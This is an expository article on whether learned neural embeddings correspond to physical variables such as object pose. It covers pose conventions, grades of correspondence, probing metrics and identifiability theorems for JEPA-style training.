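# Whether learned neural embeddings correspond to physical variables such as object pose

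## What it means for an embedding to correspond to a physical variable

An embedding, or latent, is the list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input and passes on to its later steps. For an image, the list often has hundreds or thousands of entries. Nobody assigns the entries meanings in advance; training shapes them to help with the task. The scene in the image can be described much more briefly by which objects are present, where they are and which way they face. An embedding corresponds to these physical variables to the extent that particular entries, or simple combinations of them, track particular physical quantities. This matters to robot builders because controllers and safety monitors work with positions and angles. It matters to researchers who study the insides of networks because a good match would let a person work out what is in a scene from its embedding.

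An object's class is its category, such as mug or chair, and its pose is its position and orientation. A rigid object's pose has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for orientation, because the object can turn about three independent axes. *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (2025), the report of a pose estimation competition, writes a pose as a matrix [R | t], where R is a 3×3 rotation matrix and t is a translation vector. R has nine entries, but they cannot vary freely, and *Accurate and efficient zero-shot 6D pose estimation with frozen foundation models* (2025) gives the usual count of three degrees of freedom for R and three for t. The set of all three-dimensional rotations is called SO(3). Orientation is harder to encode than position because angles wrap around, so an object turned through 360 degrees returns to its original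 orientation.

### A pose exists only relative to a frame

The matrix [R | t] converts coordinates in the object's own frame into coordinates in the camera's frame. Someone has to choose the origin of the object's frame and the directions of its axes. The choice is not obvious for a mug, whose front could be the side with the handle, the opposite side, or neither.

Datasets define an object's front, top and back by convention. Sommer, Akopyan and Kortylewski (2026), in *Every9D-22M*, a collection of 22.8 million pose-labeled images, set rules for more than a thousand categories. A chair's front is the side opposite the backrest. Mugs and frying pans share a rule. The top is the direction in which the object stands, and the back points away from the working end when someone holds it in one hand. This puts a pan's handle at the back, and presumably a mug's too. Other papers use different conventions.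 The glossary of *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2026), a test of how well language models that accept images judge orientation, describes the usual mug as upright "with the handle to the side", and *DiffusionNOCS* (2024) runs the x-axis through the handle. Robot designers also choose frames for convenience. In *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026), the controller works entirely in a frame centered on the mug, so that one grasping strategy works for every placement of the mug on the table.

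Suppose two conventions for the mug's orientation differ by a fixed rotation C. A mug with orientation R under one convention has orientation RC under the other, so the nine numbers differ even though the mug and the photograph are the same. Every entry of RC is a weighted sum of entries of R, so any test of correspondence that reads orientation from an embedding by weighted sums will work equally well under both conventions.

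That argument fails when C changes from one category to the next, as it does in practice. *OmniNOCS* (2024) lists mismatched pose conventions among datasets as a key challenge for models trained on several of them. Fischer, Sundermeyer and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos*. They trained a network on about 160,000 videos of objects without any labels for canonical pose, and the network learned its own frame. To score it on the Objectron benchmark, they had to convert that frame to the benchmark's. With a separate conversion for each category, 69.2% of predictions came within 30 degrees of the label. With one conversion for all categories, the figure was 55.3%, because a few categories, including books and laptops, were internally consistent but had their axes assigned differently from the benchmark's. So about 14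 points of apparent error came from differing conventions. A low score for reading pose across many classes may have the same cause.

For some objects, part of the frame is undefined. Under the rules of Sommer and colleagues, a bottle has only an up direction, so its rotation about that axis is not a physical variable that an embedding could match. A mug does have a defined rotation about its vertical axis, but an image does not determine it when the handle is out of sight.

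### Five grades of correspondence

Suppose an object is on a table at x = 3, y = 1, and a network embeds the scene as two components, (x+y)/√2 and (x−y)/√2, which are about 2.83 and 1.41. Neither component equals x or y, but both coordinates can be recovered exactly. The sum of the components divided by √2 is 3, and the first minus the second, divided by √2, is 1. Whether this embedding "contains" x depends on the criterion, and people use at least five different ones.

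In the weakest sense, an embedding corresponds to a physical variable x if some function, however complicated or nonlinear, can compute x from the embedding. Very few representations fail this test. Even the raw pixels of a clear photograph pass, since a good enough vision program can compute the object's position from them. Passing therefore shows little more than that the network kept the information about x.

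A variable x is **linearly readable** from an embedding if a weighted sum of the embedding's components, plus a constant, gives x. The table example meets this condition with weights of 0.71 and 0.71.

An embedding recovers the true variables **up to a rotation** if it equals Qs, where s is the list of true variables and Q is an orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths and angles. Orthogonal matrices include reflections, such as the one in the table example, which combines a 45-degree turn with a flip. An embedding that stored (10x, y/10) would be linearly readable but would fail this test, because it stretches distances in x and shrinks those in y. The difference matters for planning. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that if the cost of a plan does not change when the space rotates, planning in an embedding of the form Qs gives the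 same best plan at the same cost as planning in the true variables.

In a **component-aligned** embedding, one component, or one small known group of components, carries one physical variable and nothing else. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, use a strict version in which every component equals one true variable, up to sign and the order of the components. To show why this is useful, they give the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a knife. Suppose an embedding mixes the cup's position x and the knife's position y as in the table example. Raising the first component by 1 moves the cup from 3 to 3.71 and the knife from 1 to 1.71. To move only the cup by 1, a person has to add 0.71 to both components, which requires first working out how the embedding mixes the two positions.

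Some embeddings are designed to correspond to physical variables. *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2024) includes a design that splits the latent vector into a part that training ties to physical quantities and a part that holds the remaining visual detail.

If x and y are coordinates of a single object, the embedding (2.83, 1.41) *is* component-aligned for anyone who measures the table along its diagonals. A claim that an embedding's components match an object's position is therefore partly a claim about which axes are used. This doesn't apply to the cup and the knife, because they are separate objects whichever axes are used.

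The remaining grade is whether the network **uses the variable in its own computation**. An outsider may be able to extract a variable that the network doesn't use. For example, half of an embedding could hold a perfect copy of the pose while all later steps take input only from the other half. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) tested whether a linear readout recovers a physical parameter from frozen networks and whether the networks' forecasts depend on it. Some forecasts did not depend on a parameter that was linearly readable, and some depended on a parameter that no linear readout could extract.

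The five grades are only partly ordered. Use can be present or absent at any of the other four. Under Zheng and colleagues' strict definition of component alignment, each of those four implies the ones before it. Under the looser definition, component alignment can occur without linear readability. For example, a component that stores x³ carries x and nothing else, but no weighted sum turns x³ into x.

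### Probes and scores

The standard tool for testing correspondence is the probe, a small model trained to predict a known quantity from an embedding while the network that produced the embedding stays frozen. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the embedding's components, while an MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe is a small neural network. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes a typical setup, with 50,000 embeddings for training and 5,000 for testing. Its linear probe uses ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a small penalty on large weights, and its MLP probe is a two-layer network with 256 hidden units.

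*Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) reasonably treats the linear probe as a measure of "direct accessibility" and the MLP probe as a check on whether the information can still be recovered nonlinearly. The *Spectral-Target* paper goes further and takes a higher MLP score as a sign of a more entangled embedding, which is right only when the linear probe does badly on the same quantity. An MLP can also fit a weighted sum, so a well-organized embedding scores high on both probes.

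Researchers then score the probe's predictions on data held out from its training. R², the coefficient of determination, is 1 minus the mean squared prediction error divided by the variance of the true values. A perfect probe gets 1, a probe that always guesses the average gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative score. Pearson's r, which *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports alongside the mean squared error, measures how closely predictions and true values follow a straight line, whatever its slope. This makes it less strict than R². For example, a probe that always predicts half the true displacement from the average gets r = 1 but R² = 0.75.

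Neither score can detect component alignment, because a linear probe can undo any mixing. Researchers measure alignment with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which involves no trained readout. It pairs embedding components with true variables and takes what *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) calls "the average absolute correlation between matched coordinates". In the table example, if x and y vary independently and by equal amounts, each component has a correlation of 1/√2 with its partner, so the MCC is 0.71 even though R² is 1.

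| Test | Result for the table example | Grade it can test |
|---|---|---|
| R² or r of an MLP probe | 1 | Recoverable by some nonlinear function |
| R² or r of a linear probe | 1 | Linearly readable |
| Error left after fitting the best rotation or reflection | 0 | Recovered up to a rotation |
| MCC | 0.71 | Component-aligned |
| Changing the embedding and watching the output | Depends on the later layers | Used by the network |

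MCC can be misleadingly high or low. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested scores, including MCC and R², on artificial embeddings whose relation to the true variables was known exactly. When the true variables were strongly correlated with one another, MCC approached 1 even for embeddings that thoroughly mixed them, because a mixture of correlated variables correlates with each of them. When an embedding had half as many components as there were samples, MCC reached 0.83 for pure random noise, because with enough components some will match the variables by chance. Conversely, an embedding that stores an angle as its sine and cosine loses no information, but its MCC is only about 0.85 because no single component matches the angle. R² was more reliable than MCC with correlated variables and with noise.

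*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) partly remedies the first two problems by picking the best-matching component for each concept on one dataset and measuring the correlations on another, where the concepts are uncorrelated. Another problem is that MCC scores only the matched pairs. Joshi and colleagues found that an embedding could keep one variable, drop all the others and still get an MCC of 1. If the variables are independent, the R² of a probe for the full set falls to roughly the fraction of variables kept.

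### When a readout counts as a world model

The phrase "world model" usually means a network trained to predict how a scene changes, often given an action. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use it for something inside a network, and they give a careful account of when a successful probe is meaningful. Their definition covers only the current state of the world and does not require the network to simulate the effects of actions.

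An observation function α turns the world W into input data X. The first half of a network, f₁, computes an embedding Z from X, and the second half, f₂, computes an output Y from Z. A world model consists of a simplified picture M of the world, a function φ that computes M directly from the world, and a function g that computes M from the embedding. Both must give the same result, so φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α. For a mug in front of a camera, φ is a person's measurement of the mug's pose in an agreed frame, and g is a probe that computes the pose from the embedding.

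Both functions must come from a class of simple functions fixed in advance. Without that restriction, the definition would be empty because any function of the embedding would count as a model of something. For g, the suggested classes include small MLPs, linear maps and the selection of a single coordinate, which correspond respectively to nonlinear recovery, linear readability and component alignment, three of the five grades. Recovery up to a rotation has no counterpart because the definition requires only a simple readout, not that the embedding preserve distances. Klindt and colleagues use "world model" in yet another sense. They call a representation a world model when it linearly recovers the world's latent variables, whether or not anything downstream uses it.

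Li and colleagues then add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could have computed M directly from the input data. In synthetic experiments by Klindt and colleagues, a linear probe on the raw observations already reached an R² between 0.73 and 0.78, so a trained embedding that scored 0.75 there would have been no evidence of learning. Li and colleagues suggest a random network as a further baseline when the input and the embedding differ greatly in size.

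A world model is *emergent* if, in addition, no simple function could compute M from the network's output. Otherwise the task forces the variable into the embedding. For example, a network trained to output a mug's pose will have the pose in its last hidden layer, so we learn very little by confirming this with a probe. Both conditions are controls, and they apply to every grade of readability.

The *causal* condition matches the grade of use. A model is causally complete if M alone determines the network's output, a strict requirement that the authors expect to be met mainly in small synthetic tasks. The weaker version requires only that M determine some aspect of the output. Their example is a 2017 network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative text when the researchers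 fixed that neuron at 0 and positive text when they fixed it at 1, so the neuron controlled the tone of the text without determining the next character.

Finally, a world model may be *local*, holding only for some states of the world. Li and colleagues suspect that researchers will find at most local world models in general-purpose networks. With a local model of pose, a readout would work for mugs on a table, for example, but fail for mugs in a sink or for chairs.

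## Arguments for and against expecting readable representations

Most image networks train without pose labels, and nothing in the training explicitly requires them to store pose in a readable form. There are still reasons to think pose might end up readable, and reasons to doubt it. These arguments support different degrees of correspondence, so a sound argument may still be little help to someone who wants to read a mug's angle from a particular component.

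### Physical variables are a short description of an image

DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, treat each image of a face as a point in a space with one axis per pixel, or 14,400 dimensions for a 120 by 120 image. When the face only turns left and right or up and down, the point moves along a curved two-dimensional surface. DiCarlo and Cox call the set of points that one object can produce its object manifold. An object on a turntable has an even simpler manifold, which Bakry, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2015) treat as a closed curve in *Digging Deep into the Layers of CNNs*, because a single angle determines the image and a full turn restores the original image.

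A network that compresses an image of 14,400 pixel values into a narrow embedding and then reconstructs it can't store every value. It can store the object's appearance and angle, and compute the pixels from those. A network that predicts the next frame of a video also has to track where objects are. Both compression and prediction therefore favor embeddings that contain the object's pose.

Compression is a strong argument that some function can recover pose from the embedding, but a weak argument that the format will be convenient. It limits how many numbers the network keeps but doesn't determine which ones. For example, the pairs (x+y, x−y) and (x³, y³) are as short a description of a position as (x, y).

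Prediction narrows the choice of embedding a little. Suppose a ball rolls across a table at constant speed and passes x = 1, 2 and 3 in successive frames. A simple predictor can double the second value and subtract the first, which gives the third, 2×2 − 1 = 3. The same rule works for any weighted sum of the coordinates x and y. It fails for x³, whose values are 1, 8 and 27, because it predicts 15 instead of 27. A simple predictor therefore favors embeddings in which position is linearly readable, but it doesn't favor x over x+y. A deep predictor could undo the cubing, so this preference should weaken as predictors become more powerful.

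The argument also depends on the training task. If training penalizes every wrong pixel, a shadow across half the picture may matter more than the angle of a small mug. A classifier has to output "mug" at every angle, so the most compact embedding for its purpose leaves the angle out. For this reason, Bakry and colleagues describe pose estimation and categorization as contradictory tasks.

### Later layers work mostly with weighted sums

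*Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) notes that deep networks for object recognition end in a linear classifier. The classifier computes a score w·z + b for each class, where z is the embedding, w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and picks the class with the highest score. Training therefore favors embeddings in which flat boundaries separate the classes.

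DiCarlo and Cox built their account of primate vision on the same idea, which they call untangling. In their example, images of two faces, Joe and Sam, form two manifolds in pixel space that wind around each other like crumpled sheets of paper. The manifolds don't cross, so each image contains the information about who is in it, but no flat boundary separates them. The visual system transforms the image in stages until such a boundary exists, and a single downstream neuron can then detect Joe with a thresholded weighted sum.

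Their main evidence comes from the inferotemporal cortex, or IT, the last stage of the brain's recognition pathway. Linear classifiers identified an object's category from the firing rates of about 200 monkey IT neurons, even when the object's position and size changed. Nonlinear classifiers did not do much better. The same linear classifiers failed on an equal number of simulated neurons from V1, the first cortical stage. So the good results came from the format of the IT representation rather than the power of the classifier.

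That evidence is about category, and a network can untangle categories whether or not it keeps pose. It can flatten each object's manifold into a sheet, where position corresponds to pose, or shrink each manifold to a point. DiCarlo and Cox simulated both. In one simulation, each artificial IT neuron responded most strongly to a preferred pose and somewhat more to one face than to the other. The two faces formed separate sheets that lined up, so the same readout could recover pose for both. In the other simulation, the neurons responded equally to every pose, so pose was lost.

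DiCarlo and Cox favor the flattened version, partly because real IT neurons are sensitive to an object's position. However, they chose the simulated neurons' responses by hand and wrote that nobody yet knew how to compute such responses from real images. The simulation shows that the arrangement is possible, but not whether training produces it.

The arrangement needs few dimensions. DiCarlo and Cox illustrate it with five flat manifolds in seven dimensions. One way to build something similar is to give each of five objects a component that equals 1 when that object is present and 0 otherwise, and to store two pose angles in the other two components. A flat boundary then separates each object from the others, and the same readout gives the pose of any of the five. *Neural population geometry* (2021) extends the untangling hypothesis to the idea that visual processing separates objects by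 identity while maintaining their pose, position and scale.

But a classifier doesn't need the two pose components. Its weights on them can be zero, in which case deleting them wouldn't change its output. *Neural population geometry* also describes a theoretical result that different combinations of manifold size, dimension and correlation can give the same degree of linear separability, so we can't tell from good classification whether the manifolds are sheets or points. Some of the separability may come simply from embeddings having many dimensions. According to *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* (2026), the probability that a flat boundary separates two classes in a well-trained embedding rises with the number of dimensions.

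Bakry and colleagues set out four possible arrangements:

| | Pose preserved | Pose collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| **Classes linearly separable** | Separate sheets, as DiCarlo and Cox propose | Each object shrinks toward a point |
| **Classes tangled** | Similar to raw pixels | Neither class nor pose is easy to read |

They were unsure which arrangement in the top row would result from training on categories, and guessed that early layers would be the better place to look for pose.

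The weighted-sum argument therefore supports linear readability only for variables that the later layers use. A network that chooses how a gripper should approach a mug benefits from having the handle's direction available to weighted sums, but a network that only names the mug doesn't. Even for variables the network uses, the argument is strongest near the output, because a variable in an earlier layer can still be made linearly readable by the layers that follow. The forecasts in *What Can Latent World Models Know?* showed that a network can use a variable that isn't linearly readable.

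### Systems that share knowledge need stable units

K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a different kind of reason in *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021): competent machines will have to write down knowledge that other machines can read, check and build on. Human language is a poor medium for this, partly because its vocabulary is not differentiable, so training cannot improve a word by adjusting it slightly (full report, *QNRs*, 2021).

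Drexler proposes quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs), which are graphs with embeddings attached. They use embeddings in place of words and links in place of grammar. An embedding can stand for any word and a graph can represent any sentence structure, so QNRs can express at least as much as human language. Drexler adds that QNRs are not sharply distinct from existing combinations of vectors and graphs.

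One reason to expect readable representations is that each stored unit has to keep its meaning outside the network that produced it. Drexler expects the units to have distinct meanings that depend little on distant context. His subject is knowledge in general, but the idea also applies to physical scenes. For example, one robot might store nodes for a mug and a table, with a link that holds the mug's pose relative to the table, and another robot might read the record the next day. A unit that mixed the mug's position with the color of the wallpaper would be of little use to the second robot.

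*QNR Prospects* (2022), a blogger's review of the report, estimates how this would affect the difficulty of inspection. If one enormous matrix mixes unrelated knowledge, such as the digits of pi and philosophical ideas, the reviewer expects the difficulty of finding a particular belief to grow roughly in proportion to the amount of stored knowledge. With many small units, the difficulty of understanding any one of them might grow at worst with the logarithm of the number of concepts. Going from a thousand concepts to a million would then make the job twice as hard, rather than a thousand times as hard. These are guesses, and the reviewer warns that the subject was at the limit of their understanding. They also say that QNRs seem to require a standardized semantic space, and doubt that people could build one by adding a few concepts at a time.

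However, a stable code need not be one that humans can read directly. Two robots that both store the position (3, 1) as (2.83, 1.41), the mixed coordinates from the earlier table example, can exchange positions without error. A shared code also helps human readers, because anyone who works it out once can read every record written in it. That is very useful, but it is linear readability with a reusable probe, not component alignment.

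Drexler concedes that, in the worst plausible case, a person could tell what a QNR was about, such as stars and not molecules, while its content remained substantially opaque. By analogy, a person might find the mug's node but be unable to read the mug's pose from the embedding in it. In a later exchange about messages between AI systems, collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler agreed that the form of human language does not ensure that humans can interpret the content. Drexler thought other AI systems could probably explain such messages, but that relying on this would be unwise.

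The argument also barely applies to an ordinary image encoder, which passes its embedding only to its own later layers. It applies better to an encoder that many separate programs use. But if the encoder stays frozen while the programs adapt to it, their requirements don't affect the embedding's format.

### More features than dimensions

One argument against expecting readable representations is that networks may use distributed coding, in which a pattern across many neurons represents a concept, rather than local coding, in which a single neuron does. Individual components of an embedding can correspond to physical variables only if the coding is close to local. In superposition, an extreme form of distributed coding, a network stores more features than its embedding has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

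For example, a two-dimensional embedding could represent three features with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each feature's reading is the dot product of the embedding and that feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring the negative ones gives the right answer. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both strengths come out at half their true value. If all three are present at strength 1, they cancel, and the embedding is the same as for an empty scene. Different weights would not help, because weighted sums of two numbers cannot recover three independent ones.

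So superposition works well for features that rarely occur together. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested whether concepts add up in this way. They gave an image network pictures of an elephant, a pink ball and both together. The sum of the first two embeddings was close to the third, as it was for photographs of a dog and a cat. Over ten further examples, the effect was statistically significant in the embeddings but not in the raw pixels. This shows that concepts add, but not that the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

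Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues think sparse coding can solve the problem of superposition. This method rewrites an embedding as a combination of as few features as possible from a long list. They cite a 2012 study of word representations in which people judged whether individual components had a coherent meaning. Precision on this task was 46% for a standard method and 92% for a sparse one. Words are a favorable case for sparse coding, however, because most concepts are absent from most sentences.

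Pose is a harder case, because every visible object has one. If an encoder handled a thousand classes of object and each class had its own directions for the six degrees of freedom, it would need 6,000 directions, which is more than the number of components in most embeddings. If all classes shared the same directions, as in DiCarlo and Cox's lined-up sheets, a handful would be enough. But when a scene contains two objects and their embeddings add, their positions along a shared direction add too. A mug at x = 3 and a bowl at x = 5 give a total of 8, and so do a mug at 2 and a bowl at 6. A network can avoid this by keeping a separate vector for each object or each patch of the image. When a single vector summarizes a crowded scene, pose will probably be either mixed up with class or partly lost.

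### Nothing rewards human axes

Suppose the layer after an embedding z computes Wz, where W is a weight matrix. For any invertible matrix A, replacing z with Az and W with WA⁻¹ leaves the network's outputs unchanged, because WA⁻¹Az = Wz. A training loss that depends only on the outputs is therefore the same whether the embedding stores an object's x and y coordinates in separate components or mixes them.

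Many training methods penalize the sum of the squared weights. This penalty changes when A stretches the space but not when A rotates it, so it still permits the mixture in the table example.

Real networks are not perfectly symmetric. Many apply a nonlinear function to each component separately, such as replacing negative values with zero, and rotating before this step gives a different result from rotating after it. This can distinguish individual components from other directions, but nothing connects them to the axes a person would choose. The front of a mug is a human convention, and a network trained without pose labels has little information about it. To get particular axes, researchers have to add something to the training that singles them out, and there are proofs about when this works.

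It would be a mistake to conclude that a mixed embedding is a bad one.

DiCarlo and Cox argue that the brain does not aim for single neurons that respond to one object whatever its pose, because a population of neurons that are less tolerant of pose changes can represent both the object's identity and its pose.

### Whether the complexity moves elsewhere

An engineer could respond by forcing the network to use readable parts. A commenter on Drexler's AI Alignment Forum post about QNRs objected to this, citing "conservation of computation". The commenter argued that an unrestricted learning system would probably represent the world in complicated ways that don't reduce to a simple graph. If designers restrict the system to simple graphs of human-readable pieces and it performs just as well, the complicated processing is presumably still happening in the parts they left unrestricted. The commenter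 added that the restriction works against the training process, so it becomes less useful as training becomes more powerful, but still thought that QNRs could help people understand a system in broad strokes.

Drexler replied that the phrase "conservation of computation" was unclear, but that the distribution of computation, learning and capacity does affect where knowledge ends up. Drexler envisioned many systems doing different tasks, each with enough resources for its own task but not vastly more, and rejected the idea of a single agent with one search process behind it. Opaque networks would still handle skilled action and conversation, complementing a large shared store of knowledge.

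The reply doesn't show that the hidden processing would go away, and even on its account some parts will be opaque. Its best point is that a small unrestricted part can't hold everything, so much of the knowledge has to pass through the readable store. The same applies to an embedding with some components reserved for pose and the rest left free. If the free part is large, the network can keep a second copy of the pose there and ignore the reserved components, which is harder to do if the free part is small.

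### What readability would make possible

The practical benefits depend on different degrees of correspondence. A person can inspect a scene with any probe that works, even a nonlinear one, if there are enough labeled examples to train it. If each component of the embedding matched a single physical variable, most of the work of labeling examples and training a probe would be unnecessary.

Editing one variable at a time is more demanding, because even a good linear probe may not give the direction that changes its variable alone. Suppose an embedding stores a cup's position x and a knife's position y as (x+y, y). The probe for x subtracts the second component from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. Adding (1, 0) to the embedding moves only the cup, while a step along the probe's weights, such as (0.5, −0.5), moves the cup by 1 and the knife by −0.5. The probe and edit directions coincide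 when the embedding recovers the variables up to a rotation, which is a practical reason to want that grade of recovery. Even a correct edit has no effect unless later layers use the variable, and straight-line edits can fail where a network stores a quantity along a curve.

Monitoring means running a probe continuously, for example to stop a robot arm when a cup of hot coffee tilts too far. An accurate probe is enough to track the cup, but to predict what the robot will do next, the probe must read the same copy of the variable that the controller uses.

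### What each argument predicts

| Argument | Prediction about pose | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | Networks trained to reconstruct or predict images keep pose in some form, and pure classifiers keep less | Classifiers keep just as much |
| Weighted sums | Pose becomes linearly readable where later layers use it | Networks rely on pose that only nonlinear probes can read |
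| Shared units | One readout works for every system that uses the same store | Each system needs its own readout |
| Superposition | Linear readouts get worse with more classes and more objects per scene, and sparse coding helps | A few directions give the pose of every class, even in crowded scenes |
| No reward for axes | Linear probes score well but MCC is low, and retraining from a new random start changes the mixture | Separate training runs put the same variable in a single component without any added incentive |
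| Conservation of computation | Pose also appears outside the components reserved for it, and scrambling those components does little harm | Scrambling them ruins performance, and the free part contains no pose |

Several of these predictions are compatible. For example, high linear readability with poor component alignment would fit both the weighted-sum argument and the absence of any reward for human axes. The untangling and superposition arguments conflict more directly about whether different classes share the same pose directions. Training a probe on mugs and testing it on chairs would help decide between them, if the labels for both classes use the same convention for which side is the front.

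## What theorems say training can recover

Several theorems give conditions under which a training objective makes a network recover a scene's true variables instead of an arbitrary mixture of them. Variables are identifiable if every network that fully optimizes a stated objective, on data that meet stated assumptions, recovers them up to a known ambiguity, such as a rotation. For pose, the assumptions are usually more doubtful than the proofs.

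### Separate images are not enough

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a family of methods for recovering independent variables from data that mix them. In the best-known result, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that this is impossible in general when the mixing function is nonlinear and unknown. A camera applies such a function, because pixel values don't change in proportion to an object's position. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a corresponding impossibility result for networks trained to separate the factors of a scene without labels.

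Klindt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a spiral. The map g(z) = R(π‖z‖)z rotates a point z in the plane about the origin by an angle proportional to its distance ‖z‖ from the origin. A point at distance 0.5 turns by 90 degrees, one at distance 1 by 180 degrees, and one at distance 2 by a full circle. If an object slides in a straight line through (0.5, 0), (1, 0), (1.5, 0) and (2, 0), its spiral coordinates are (0, 0.5), (−1, 0), (0, −1.5) and (2, 0).

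Suppose the object's two true coordinates are independent standard Gaussians (mean 0, variance 1). The distribution of positions is then the same in every direction, and the spiral only moves each point around its own circle, so the spiral coordinates are also independent standard Gaussians. A training method that uses only separate images, and scores an embedding by the distribution of its values, therefore can't distinguish the true coordinates from the spiral ones. By direct calculation, the best linear probe on the spiral coordinates would recover the true ones with an R² of only about 0.01, although a nonlinear probe could undo the spiral perfectly.

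Theorems that guarantee recovery therefore need extra information, such as consecutive video frames, labels for related quantities, deliberate changes to the scene, or restrictions on the mixing function.

### What pairs of frames add

Klindt and colleagues use pairs of frames in their theorem about a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns by predicting the embedding of a related or future input instead of its pixels. One version, LeJEPA, has two training goals. Alignment pulls together the embeddings of two related views, such as neighboring video frames. A regularizer called SIGReg pushes the distribution of embeddings toward a standard Gaussian with independent components. Without a regularizer, the network could achieve perfect alignment by giving every image the same embedding.

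The theorem also needs assumptions about the world. A scene has N true variables z, and an unknown function turns them into an image. The variables are independent and change independently, their distribution is the same in both frames, and each new value is a function of the old one plus independent noise. The main result adds that every variable is a standard Gaussian that changes by the rule

z′ = ρz + √(1−ρ²) η,

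where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between frames. With ρ = 0.9, a variable at 2 moves to 1.8 on average, with random variation of about 0.44 around that.

Let h be the map from the true variables to the embedding, through the camera and the network, and let z and z′ be the true variables in consecutive frames. Training minimizes the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² while keeping h(z) a standard Gaussian. Since each of the embedding's N components has variance 1, this average equals 2N minus twice the sum of each component's correlation with itself in the next frame. The best embedding is therefore the one whose components are most predictable from frame to frame.

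Nonlinear functions of the variables are less predictable than the variables themselves. For example, the expected value of z′² − 1, given z, is ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1). A component built from z² − 1 therefore has a correlation of ρ² between frames, while z has a correlation of ρ. The cubic z³ − 3z has ρ³. These functions are the Hermite polynomials. Any function of Gaussian variables with finite variance is a sum of such pieces, and pieces of different degrees don't correlate across frames. If a fraction w₁ of a component's variance is linear, w₂ quadratic, w₃ cubic and so on, its correlation between frames is

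w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ,

with equality only when w₁ = 1. At ρ = 0.9, a component that is 80% linear and 20% cubic has a correlation of 0.866, so training can still improve it. At the optimum every component is a weighted sum of the true variables. The components must also be uncorrelated with variance 1, which forces the weights to form an orthogonal matrix Q. The embedding is then h(z) = Qz, the grade of correspondence described earlier as recovery up to a rotation. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in the proof assistant Lean, taking some standard background results as given.

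The spiral shows why alignment helps. The points (1, 0) and (1.1, 0) are 0.1 apart, but their spiral coordinates are 0.34 apart, so the scrambled embedding has a higher alignment penalty. In simulations, a small network trained on pairs of spiral points recovered the original cloud up to a rotation. Both goals were necessary. The best settings gave a linear R² above 0.97, but when SIGReg and alignment had equal weight, R² fell to about 0 and the embeddings, though still Gaussian, contained no information about the scene.

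Real training stops short of the optimum, but a further theorem bounds the resulting error. Let δ be the alignment loss in excess of the lowest value possible for an embedding with the same total variance, and let ε measure how far the embedding's covariance matrix is from the identity. With D = δ/(2ρ(1−ρ)), some orthogonal matrix Q gives an average squared error ‖h(z) − Qz‖² of at most D + (ε + D)². For two variables with ρ = 0.95, δ = 0.0095 and ε = 0.05, D is 0.1 and the bound is about 0.12, or 6% of the total variance of 2. With ρ = 0.99 and the same δ and ε, the bound rises to 0.76. The same excess alignment loss therefore allows a larger error when the paired frames are nearly identical. The theorem doesn't cover how much data training needs or whether it will get close to the optimum.

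In larger simulations, with up to 2,048 variables, linear R² stayed above 0.999. With 4,096 variables it fell to 0.66, but a larger training batch restored it. The encoder's architecture mirrored the function that had scrambled the variables, so these runs tested the training objective but didn't test whether an ordinary image network could learn to recover the variables from camera images. Adding a learned predictor, as *LeWorldModel* does, made almost no difference in a simulation with eight variables.

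Klindt and colleagues also tried embeddings with fewer components than the eight true variables. The network recovered as many dimensions as the embedding had components and lost the rest, instead of storing all eight variables in superposition. This fits the earlier argument that superposition suits features that rarely occur together, since all eight variables were always present. The paper does not establish when superposition would appear.

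### Gaussian values and similar speeds

Within this class of worlds, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which the linear guarantee holds. The proof treats each variable as a continuous random drift with density p and noise strength K. The most predictable function φ of the variable then satisfies

(K p φ′)′ / p = −λφ

for some positive λ. If φ is a straight line az + b, its slope is constant and the equation reduces to aK(log p)′ = −λ(az + b). The slope of log p is then a linear function of z, so log p is a downward parabola, which makes p a Gaussian. For any other distribution with a well-defined most predictable function, that function still increases (or decreases) throughout, but it is curved.

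A linear probe may still recover a physical variable well when the learned feature is a curved function of it. Suppose an object drifts between walls at x = −1 and x = 1 and is equally likely to be anywhere between them. In the standard model of diffusion, the most predictable function of its position is sin(πx/2), which flattens out near the walls. A linear probe on that function would still recover x with an R² of 0.99. In Klindt and colleagues' simulations, recovery was best for Gaussian variables, but with SIGReg it stayed high for a fairly wide range of other distributions.

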